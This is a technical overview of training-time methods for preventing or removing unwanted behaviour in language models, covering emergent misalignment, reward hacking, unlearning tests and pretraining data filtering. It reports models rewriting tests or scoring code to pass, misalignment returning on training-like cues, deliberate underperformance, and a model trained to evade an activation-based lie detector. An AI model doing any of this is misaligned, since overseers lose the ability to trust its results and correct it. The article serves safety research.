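# Training-time interventions against unwanted structure in AI models

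## What unwanted structure is and how training produces it

Training-time interventions are changes that developers make to how an AI model learns, to keep an ability or habit out of the model or to remove one it already has. They alter the model itself, unlike safeguards placed around a finished model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Such a model gains its abilities through a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Developers don't write these abilities by hand, so they have to work out afterwards what the numbers encode.

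### How a model learns

The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. They set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. When the model processes text, each layer computes temporary values, called activations, from those of the layer before it. The model computes new activations for each text, but its parameters stay the same once training is over.

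A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a training example. For a prompt $q$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, take an average over the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid q) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid q, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})}{T}$$

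where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Training moves the parameters a small step against the slopes and then repeats with the next examples:

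$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step.

Developers run this procedure in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large and varied body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of prompts with answers to imitate, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

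### Three examples

Unwanted structure is anything stored in a model's weights that produces behaviour or abilities its developers do not want. It might be a circuit (a set of parameters that together carry out one computation), a direction in activation space, a body of knowledge, or a habit that appears only under certain conditions. The definition does not specify a form because researchers usually see the behaviour long before they understand the mechanism, if they ever do.

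Hazardous knowledge is the simplest case of unwanted structure. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) study knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. For safety, they measure it indirectly, using a model's accuracy on a public multiple-choice test, written by subject experts, about dual-use virology and neighbouring topics. The individual questions are harmless, but a model that answers them well probably has the more dangerous knowledge too. Models learn this knowledge during pretraining, from documents scattered among hundreds of millions of others.

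Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can cause broad harmful behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment on it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes declared that AIs should enslave humans, gave plainly dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

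The control experiments narrow down the cause. Neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests produced the effect. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class, and the effect was also absent there. Betley and colleagues conclude that the code alone does not explain the result and that the intent implied by the examples matters. Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning.

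Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning did induce misalignment and that the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately, but most of this apparent realignment came from a difference in response length. Once the experimenters equalized the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The basic finding still stands, but these results are a good reason to distrust any single claim about how permanent the change is or how easily it reverses.

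Reward hacking, the third example, means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that makes it easy to measure. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It can edit both the file that holds the puzzle and the file that holds the test for checking the answer. This lets it cheat by changing the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes, instead of solving the puzzle. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, but the experimenters separately record whether the arithmetic is right. They count an attempt as reward hacking if it passes the test with a wrong solution.

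Their main experiment also shows how models can acquire such a habit. They collected about 16,000 worked answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and followed the common practice of keeping those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the answers they kept were cheats that had also passed. Models fine-tuned on this set began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero, but several started cheating within 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was cheating on 96% of problems by the end. Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated set.

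The same thing happens in larger systems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes leading models raising their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR results in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. Reward hacking can also occur without tampering with a test. According to OpenAI's explanation, which Rogero recounts, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins because a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on the resulting outputs.

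### Why a clean training score leaves the question open

A loss compares a model's outputs with training examples, so two settings of the parameters that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A crude rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front gives this answer, and so does the English rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in the training data fitted both rules. They give different answers only for sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the crude rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

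The team trained models from 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. All of them scored 100% on new ambiguous questions. On the sentences that separate the rules, every run that stabilised scored either 100% or 0%, and the remaining runs fluctuated throughout training. Other training material affected which rule a model learned, and statements with a clause embedded in the middle favoured the English rule. When the training material was mixed, the seed could determine the outcome. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports the same two clusters across 80 seeds, as well as an effect of model size. When 90% of the relevant data favoured the English rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models reached 100% and a few fell to 0%.

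*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found this in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, scored alike on the held-out data but performed differently on more demanding tests.

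Something must still settle which solution a run reaches, and simplicity is one candidate. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a solution $u$ has average loss $\ell_n(u)$ on $n$ examples and complexity $\lambda(u)$. Up to smaller terms, its cost is

$$n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

and the solution with the lower cost is the more probable one. The first term grows much faster than the second. While $n$ is small, then, a simple solution that fits slightly worse can beat a complicated one that fits better, and more data eventually reverse the order. Whether ordinary gradient training follows the same law is a hypothesis, with some experimental support.

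The insecure-code examples are ambiguous in this way. All 6,000 answers fit the rule "write vulnerable code when someone asks for code", but they also fit "be an assistant that means its users harm", and learning the second rule may take a smaller change to the weights. In the arithmetic game, a model that always solves the puzzle and a model that cheats when stuck behave identically on every puzzle they can both solve.

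### How a concern comes to light

Developers can test a model's behaviour during training. Betley and colleagues saved copies of a model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 steps and asked each copy the same questions. They counted misaligned answers and also tracked the probability the model assigned to misaligned options, which can change before any misaligned answer appears. This probability began to differ between models trained on secure code and those trained on insecure code after about 40 steps. The coding skill had diverged earlier and kept improving afterwards, so stopping the run early would not have produced the skill without the misalignment.

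Tests of this sort find only what someone thought to look for, but reading the training samples can reveal problems nobody expected. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on mixed tasks, reports that training records showed models taking finished solutions from a code repository's history or from leftover build files and being rewarded for them. At scale, an automatic monitor has to do much of this reading. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a language model that reviews the commands, file inspections and edits behind each success during reinforcement learning and flags any success that seems to depend on a shortcut.

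Internal measurements are based on a model's activations. Kaczér and colleagues describe a method that averages the activations over answers the model gives under an "evil" instruction and subtracts the average under a "helpful" one. The difference is a direction, and developers can check whether fine-tuning shifts the model's activations along it. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found that a small number of features in GPT-4o accounted for emergent misalignment, and they could induce or reduce the behaviour by changing those features, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. *An Emergent Mirage*, however, found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures, so an internal measurement that finds no problem is weak reassurance for now.

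### Where developers can change training

Kaczér and colleagues describe two things that can be changed, the training data and the training method. Splitting the second gives four places to intervene, each corresponding to a part of the update rule above.

- The examples, and when the model meets them. Developers can filter documents before pretraining, give some examples more weight, mix in benign ones, or fine-tune again afterwards. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own examples, so repairing the environment belongs here too.
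- The prompt $q$, or the activations it gives rise to. Inoculation prompting, for example, asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and drops the request at deployment.
- The objective $\mathcal{L}$. Developers can add a penalty for drifting away from a trusted earlier model, or change what earns reward.
- The parameters in $\theta$ that the update reaches. Training can be confined to an adapter, a small set of added parameters, or chosen examples can update only chosen parameters, a technique known as gradient routing.

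### Removal, suppression and conditional expression

Suppose two models fail a virology test, one because it never learned the material and the other because it learned the material but was later trained to answer badly. Removal means a model is about as far from the unwanted behaviour or ability as one that never learned it. Suppression means the structure is still in the weights but does not show under ordinary conditions. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, "creating the illusion that they have been modified".

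A relearning test can reveal the difference by fine-tuning the treated model on data that teach the unwanted ability and measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the ability back. O'Brien and colleagues note that safeguards added after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning. Their own models, pretrained on text without the hazardous documents, withstood up to 10,000 steps.

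Conditional expression is incomplete suppression, in which a behaviour is absent on most prompts but returns when a prompt contains the right cue. Betley and colleagues saw a form of this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences that a model had written under instructions to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when a question had the same format as the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) names the phenomenon and revisits the insecure-code experiments. One of the original control models, trained on data in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, had seemed harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained the later GPT-4.1 on the same data and found that it gave misaligned answers when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational.

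## Setting the test of removal before intervening

Whether a model looks harmless can depend on the test, as it did for the models trained on educational insecure code. Developers who pick a test after intervening can usually find one that their model passes, so they should write down beforehand which tests count and which results would mean failure. For some tests, they also need to save a copy of the model before the intervention and hold out some target data (the data that teach the unwanted ability). Ideally, they would also have a reference model that went through the same training without the target data.

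A plausible test of removal can still be a bad one, so it should be tried on two models before any intervention. A reference model that never learned the target material should pass, and the untreated model should fail. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models two sets of made-up facts and then tried many ways of deleting one set. For each of 45 combinations of model and random seed, they also trained a reference model that never saw the facts to be deleted. They first set fixed limits, such as a loss of at most 0.5 on the facts to be kept. The reference models, which represent perfect deletion, met the full standard in only 1 of the 45 cases. The untreated models, from which nothing had been deleted, met the 0.5 limit in only 4. The limits were so strict that almost every deletion attempt failed as well. Yang and Yeung had decided in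 advance how to interpret such a result, so they dropped the fixed limits and compared the results with the reference models instead.

### Ordinary questions and training-like prompts

The usual starting point is a behavioural evaluation. For hazardous knowledge, this is often WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A pass shows that the model doesn't give the answers when asked in roughly this way, which matters because plenty of misuse would consist of asking. But a model can pick a wrong option because it lost the fact, because it avoids the topic, or because it no longer produces sensible text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) therefore recommends also scoring open-ended answers.

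Scores on open-ended answers can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a treated model whose reply still contained the private detail, even though its word overlap with the original answer had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, methods that adjust the loss on particular sentences mostly suppressed those sentences. When the experimenters rephrased the deleted facts, 77–87% of the resulting models still showed knowledge of them. The test therefore needs phrasings that the intervention did not use.

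Prompts that resemble the training data can test for conditional habits, which appear only when certain cues are present. The tester takes features of the training examples, such as their format, their system prompt or a stated purpose, and attaches them to unrelated questions. A pass shows that these cues do not bring the behaviour back, but cues that nobody thought to test still might.

Yang and Yeung built a worst case, a "router" that sends any input naming a deleted subject to the original model, which never learned the facts, and sends everything else to the model that did. The router behaves like a model without the knowledge on every question about the deleted facts, but the second model still has the knowledge. Their statistical check on rephrased facts caught the router in 35 of 45 cases because the two models' scores were slightly inconsistent. They argue that no finite set of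 queries can rule out this kind of concealment.

### The relearning test

A relearning test checks whether the structure is still in the weights. If it is, a few small updates on target data may be enough to expose it; otherwise the model has to learn the material from scratch, at about the same pace as the reference model.

One design fixes the retraining budget and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents, five passes over them and at most 500 steps for every model. The budget is small so that the result reflects how easily the knowledge returns, not how much computing the tester used. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use 512 passages, about half a million tokens. For their 800-million-parameter models, that is roughly 1.3% of the training text on the topic.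 They set the learning rate (the step size) to a quarter of its pretraining peak, allow up to 200 passes and keep the best result on held-out text.

The alternative is to fix a threshold and measure how much training it takes to reach it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) count the steps until the treated model's loss on biology articles equals that of an ordinary model trained on everything. One unlearned model took 50 steps, and a model pretrained on strictly filtered text took 350. Full recovery is a natural threshold because the untreated model defines it. It may be too lenient if partial knowledge is dangerous, so the whole loss curve is more informative than the number of steps.

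The learning rate alone can determine the result. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) varied it for a small Llama model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's activations on target topics. They used a set of facts about fictitious authors, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Learning rate | Deleted text reproduced, treated model | Deleted text reproduced, reference model | General ability, treated model |
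|---|---|---|---|
| before relearning | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.581 |
| 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.584 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.068 | 0.587 |
| 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.103 | 0.592 |
| 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.135 | 0.550 |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.445 |

The treated model looks clean at the lowest rate, and at the highest the fine-tuning damages the model so much that the comparison means little. The update rule and the training data matter as much. Models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler update rule, recovered almost none of the knowledge. The RMU model reached 0.038 after training on target data alone, 0.039 on retain data alone (data whose lessons should be kept), and 0.461 on both together. Chen and colleagues disregard any setting in which no treated model recovers meaningfully. Testers can apply the same rule by including a model known to hide the knowledge and distrusting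 any relearning test that fails to restore it.

Models that never saw the target data also improve during a relearning test, because the test teaches them some of the material. After ten passes, Chen and colleagues' reference model rose from 0.060 to 0.365, while the RMU model reached 0.999. Roland and colleagues also expect filtered models to recover partially when the tester has much more data or computing power. The relevant measure is therefore the gap between the treated model and the reference, not whether recovery is zero. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes this comparison stricter by scoring knowledge held out of the fine-tuning data. If training on some facts restores others, those others were probably still in the weights, because the test can hardly have taught them. The paper also compares models that start from equal accuracy on the target topic,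 because gains from different starting points, such as 30% and 45%, are hard to compare.

A model can also pass the test because it is broken. When Chen and colleagues deleted the largest weights of a network, the network reproduced almost none of the target text even after relearning, but its general ability had fallen to zero. For a working model, a pass means that relearning with this budget and these settings restored the removed content no faster than in the reference, though a stronger attack might still succeed.

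### Measurements inside the model

Internal tests look for the knowledge in the activations, typically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from them. Testers should fit a new probe after the intervention, because activations can change greatly and still carry the same information. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) compared a model's activations under two contrasting kinds of prompt, before and after unlearning a deceptive behaviour. Along the direction that had originally separated the two kinds, the average reading in a late layer of the model QwQ swung from +176 to −171, but newly fitted probes still told the prompts apart with 93–99% accuracy, against 99% before. This shows that the model still represents the difference between the prompts, but these activations could not settle whether it is still disposed to deceive.

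Refitting also carries a risk, because a probe with enough labelled examples may learn the task from general-purpose features. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), one treated classifier got 0% of the deleted category right in its outputs, while a refitted probe got about 75%. The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe would do on a model that never learned the category. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes that comparison by fitting the same probe to the original model and to a retrained one.

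With language models, testers can try to recover whole answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder on each layer using part of the target data, then checks what it can recover from the rest. Across three benchmarks, the unlearning methods mostly left the content readable, and a model could fail every multiple-choice question while the answers could still be recovered from its activations. Readable information need not affect behaviour, so *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) separates such observations from causal tests, in which the experimenter alters activations and watches the output. There is some evidence that the observations still matter. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), which covered models of up to 7 billion parameters, attacks succeeded more often on models with more residual knowledge.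 Passing such a test shows that one kind of readout finds no more than it finds in the reference, though a better readout might.

### Reading knowledge that a model does not reveal

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic procedure in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Here the model reads a multiple-choice question, and the method records the activation $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. On a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the method averages the difference between the right option and the wrong ones:

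$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,c(q)} - \frac{1}{k_q - 1}\sum_{j \neq c(q)} x_{q,j}\right)$$

where $c(q)$ is the correct option and $k_q$ the number of options. For a new question, the option whose activation points furthest along $w$ counts as the one that the model recognises.

Dingeto instructed eight models to answer wrongly. The method still picked out the right answer 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions whose answers the models did not know. It also worked on models trained to deliberately underperform. The direction seems to play a modest causal role, since adding it to a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

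When Dingeto used RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39, about the level for unknown questions (0.35). Dingeto takes this as evidence that the knowledge is gone rather than held back, but that seems too strong, because models treated with RMU recovered quickly in relearning tests by Chen and colleagues and by Shilov and colleagues. Those tests used different models, but RMU works by disrupting activations, so a readout that depends on activations could drop while the weights still hold most of the knowledge.

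Dingeto claims less than the phrase "lie detector" suggests. Erasure here means that no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge out, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. The method needs a list of candidate answers, which it can build from the model's own samples for short factual questions but not for open-ended reasoning. It can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. The cleanest unlearning result, in which the damage stayed mostly within one topic, comes from a single run. Dingeto also trained a model to evade the method, and its recognition fell to the level for unknown items while it kept its ability. This held even after Dingeto refitted the readout, so developers who want to rely on such a test should keep it out of training.

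### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

A reference model gives the most direct test of removal, but raw differences in loss are hard to interpret. Late in training, a small improvement can cost a great deal of computing. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into training time. They train a baseline model on all the data and fit a curve $L_i(s)$ for its loss on dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ after $s$ steps. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps that corresponds to any loss. The compute ratio divides the treated model's number of steps by the baseline's:

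$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s_{\text{treated}}}{s_{\text{baseline}}}, \qquad s = L_i^{-1}(\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is each model's final loss on the dataset and $L_i^{-1}$ is the curve read backwards.

Take some invented numbers. The baseline's loss on virology text follows $L(s) = 10\,s^{-0.1}$, and it trains for 100,000 steps, so it finishes at $10 \times 100{,}000^{-0.1} \approx 3.16$. The treated model has a loss of 3.5. Inverting the curve gives

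$$s = \left(\frac{10}{3.5}\right)^{10} \approx 36{,}000$$

and a compute ratio of about 0.36. A rise in loss of only 11% puts the model back to where the baseline was after roughly a third of its training.

Whether the treated model's 0.36 is good depends on the reference. Suppose a filtered model has a loss of 3.6, which gives a similar ratio of 0.27. After the same relearning test, the treated model has a loss of 3.2 and the filtered one 3.4. Their ratios are now 0.89 and 0.48, which shows that the treated model had kept much of the knowledge. Even filtered models do not score zero in practice. In Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, filtered models scored 0.65 on stories about deadlines, presumably because a model that knows ordinary English can already predict much of their text.

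How much a match with the reference shows depends on the material used to test it. Yang and Yeung looked at treated models that came close to the reference on the phrasings used in training. On rephrased versions of the deleted facts, these models' loss was on average 2.82 lower than on facts they had never learned, so they still knew something about the deleted facts. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also reports that some methods scored almost perfectly on a standard comparison but still differed from the retrained model in other respects. The reference itself varies between training runs. When Yang and Yeung retrained it, its scores on individual facts typically shifted by up to about 0.9, and by up to 2.9 in one model family, so smaller gaps between the reference and a treated model mean little. A model that passes against several reference runs on new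 phrasings behaves as though it had never seen the target data, but it may still be dangerous if the remaining data teach the same thing.

### When a high loss misleads

Any measure based on loss can also overstate removal, particularly after ablation, which means setting part of a network to zero. Suppose an ablated model gives each correct Spanish word a probability of $e^{-15}$, so its loss on Spanish is 15. That is worse than guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, which would give a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$. Some of the ablated model's loss comes from the ablation lowering its outputs for all Spanish words, and a simple correction could undo that part.

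Shilov and colleagues apply the correction to every model in the comparison, including the filtered ones, before they measure. They add one adjustable number to the output score of each token and train only these numbers, minimising $\ell_{\text{target}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$. The large weight on retain data stops the correction from lowering the target loss by raising the retain loss. Since each number is the same in every context, the correction can restore the model's estimate of how common a word is but can supply few facts, if any. They also check the distribution of losses over individual tokens, in case a few extreme values account for a high average.

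An adversary could deliberately produce the same illusion. Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the output scores of the correct answers and left the rest of the model unchanged. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that ran it without further training. They point out that a relearning test would expose the change immediately.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for deleting the influence of a precisely specified dataset $F$ from a model trained on $D$. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between distributions of models:

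$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the treated model, $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is a model retrained without $F$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of outcomes and $\tau$ is a tolerance. Training a model to refuse, lowering the probability of certain answers and scrambling its activations may all be useful, but these methods have a different goal and should be called something else. By this definition, WMDP measures how well a capability is suppressed, since it doesn't specify a dataset to delete.

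Their best argument concerns abilities that generalise. A developer might train a model on mathematical reasoning examples without permission and later have to remove their influence. If the model then refused those exact problems, the removal would look successful, even if the model had kept all the skill it gained from them. Yoon and colleagues therefore want to test the model on new problems and compare its results with those of the retrained model.

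Several of the objections that Yoon and colleagues discuss have force. Retraining a frontier model is usually too expensive, so they accept a substitute if it is stated, such as a smaller retraining study or the last checkpoint before the target data was introduced. Another objection is that it is enough for a model not to answer. They agree when disclosure is the only concern, but not when the influence itself has to be removed or the result has to survive further training. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that qualifiers such as "data" or "behaviour" come with matching evidence.

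The strict definition is useful for safety work, but it doesn't cover the whole goal. A perfectly unlearned model could still work out a dangerous procedure from the data it kept, and a developer might reasonably want to remove that ability too. In practice, researchers who claim removal should compare their model with one that lacks the ability, and they should not claim removal for a method that only changes the model's answers.

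### The costs to record alongside

A test of removal needs a separate measure of the abilities the model should keep, because an intervention can easily remove something by destroying the whole model. Chen and colleagues report that gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly on the target data, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 0.446 to 0.243, but also lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 0.586 to 0.247. Both tests have four options, so the model was doing no better than guessing on either. The measure should ideally cover neighbouring topics as well as general ones, since an intervention against virology will probably hurt the rest of biology first.

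Developers who intervene during fine-tuning also need to know whether the model learned the intended task, because a penalty strong enough to prevent all learning would prevent emergent misalignment too. They can find out by comparing the model with one fine-tuned on the same data without the intervention.

Loss of coherence is the easiest side effect to overlook, because incoherent text can look like success. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a model that answered by repeating the word "always". It scored close to zero for reproducing the deleted material, which would normally indicate successful removal.

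Most methods have a strength setting that trades removal against these side effects, so comparing two methods at their default settings can mislead. Chen and colleagues varied the strength of RMU and of their own pruning method, then compared only versions with nearly equal general ability. Under relearning, the pruned models still regained 1.9 to 4.9 times less of what had been removed than the RMU models did, so their advantage was not simply due to lower general ability.

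## Filtering and timing the pretraining data

The strictest test of removal compares a treated model with one that never saw the target data. Developers can instead train such a model from the start by filtering the target data out of the pretraining text, which leaves the model little to learn the unwanted knowledge from. But they must decide what counts as target data before an expensive training run, and then find nearly all of it. If they discover the problem in a finished model, they have to pretrain again to use this method.

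### Filtering documents

A document filter scores each document for how likely it is to teach the unwanted material and drops those above a threshold. Running a good classifier over a whole pretraining corpus is expensive, so O'Brien and colleagues put a cheap check in front of it:

1. A large language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on topics close to biological weapons. These terms form a blocklist.
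2. A string search looks for the terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the corpus, stay in without further review.
3. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and drops those that score above the threshold.

Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The team then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strong filter dropped every document the string search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and dropped about 5% of documents there.

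The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities, but they did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. This format matters because always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original four-option test.

These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on target data. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also left their level of hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, since anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data. The WMDP datasets and tests, though fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make.

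### Missed target data and lost useful data

At every threshold, a filter misses some target documents and removes some others by mistake. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are target documents. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report results for a classifier that finds medical documents, which they used as a safe substitute for hazardous knowledge. When they removed the highest-scoring 20% of the corpus, they caught 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of what they removed was medical. When they removed only 5%, 94% of it was medical, but they caught only about half of the medical documents. The threshold that best balanced missing medical documents against removing other text would have left 15% of the medical documents in the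 training text. Glarou and Jaggi chose the 20% cut because even a few missed documents can teach a model a lot. That seems the right choice for hazardous knowledge, provided the developer can find other text to replace what the filter wrongly removes.

A classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it will filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on synthetic ones. Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on these, but it was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried it as a second step after a smaller, fine-tuned classifier. A model pretrained on the text filtered this way scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on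 unfiltered text. The team suspects this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

The smaller classifier did better alone. It lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. The effect is real, but it removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. A developer planning a large run would benefit from first pretraining two small models, one with the filter and one without.

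### Filtering tokens

Target material often appears in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through them. A document filter must either drop the whole document or keep the phrase. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, again targeting medicine while trying to preserve the neighbouring field of biology.

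Filtering single tokens first requires labels for them. A language model picks out about 600 features that concern medicine from a sparse autoencoder for an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any of the features, so that it covers the whole of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. This labelling is too slow for a full corpus, so a much smaller classifier learns to imitate it from a labelled sample. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

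With the labels in place, training can skip the medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves the text intact but drops the medical tokens from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $m_i$ is 0 if token $x_i$ is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the medical words as context for later ones, so it may learn something about them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which hides the word entirely but leaves gaps in the text.

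Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At equal medical loss, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did. The largest model trained with token removal matched the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Since masking acts directly on the loss, they also tested the models on medical exam questions, and the filtered models scored near chance. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

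In a relearning test at the largest model size, token removal took 13 times as much medical text to undo as the unlearning method RMU, while document filtering took only 1.5 times as much as RMU. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for filtering over methods applied after pretraining, but they measured correct answers rather than text loss.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold for removing text can make up for a weak classifier, since it catches nearly all the target text and a large enough model can learn the useful material from what is left. However, it still reduces performance somewhat everywhere. Gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from target data to chosen parameters, is partly an attempt to depend less on accurate labels.

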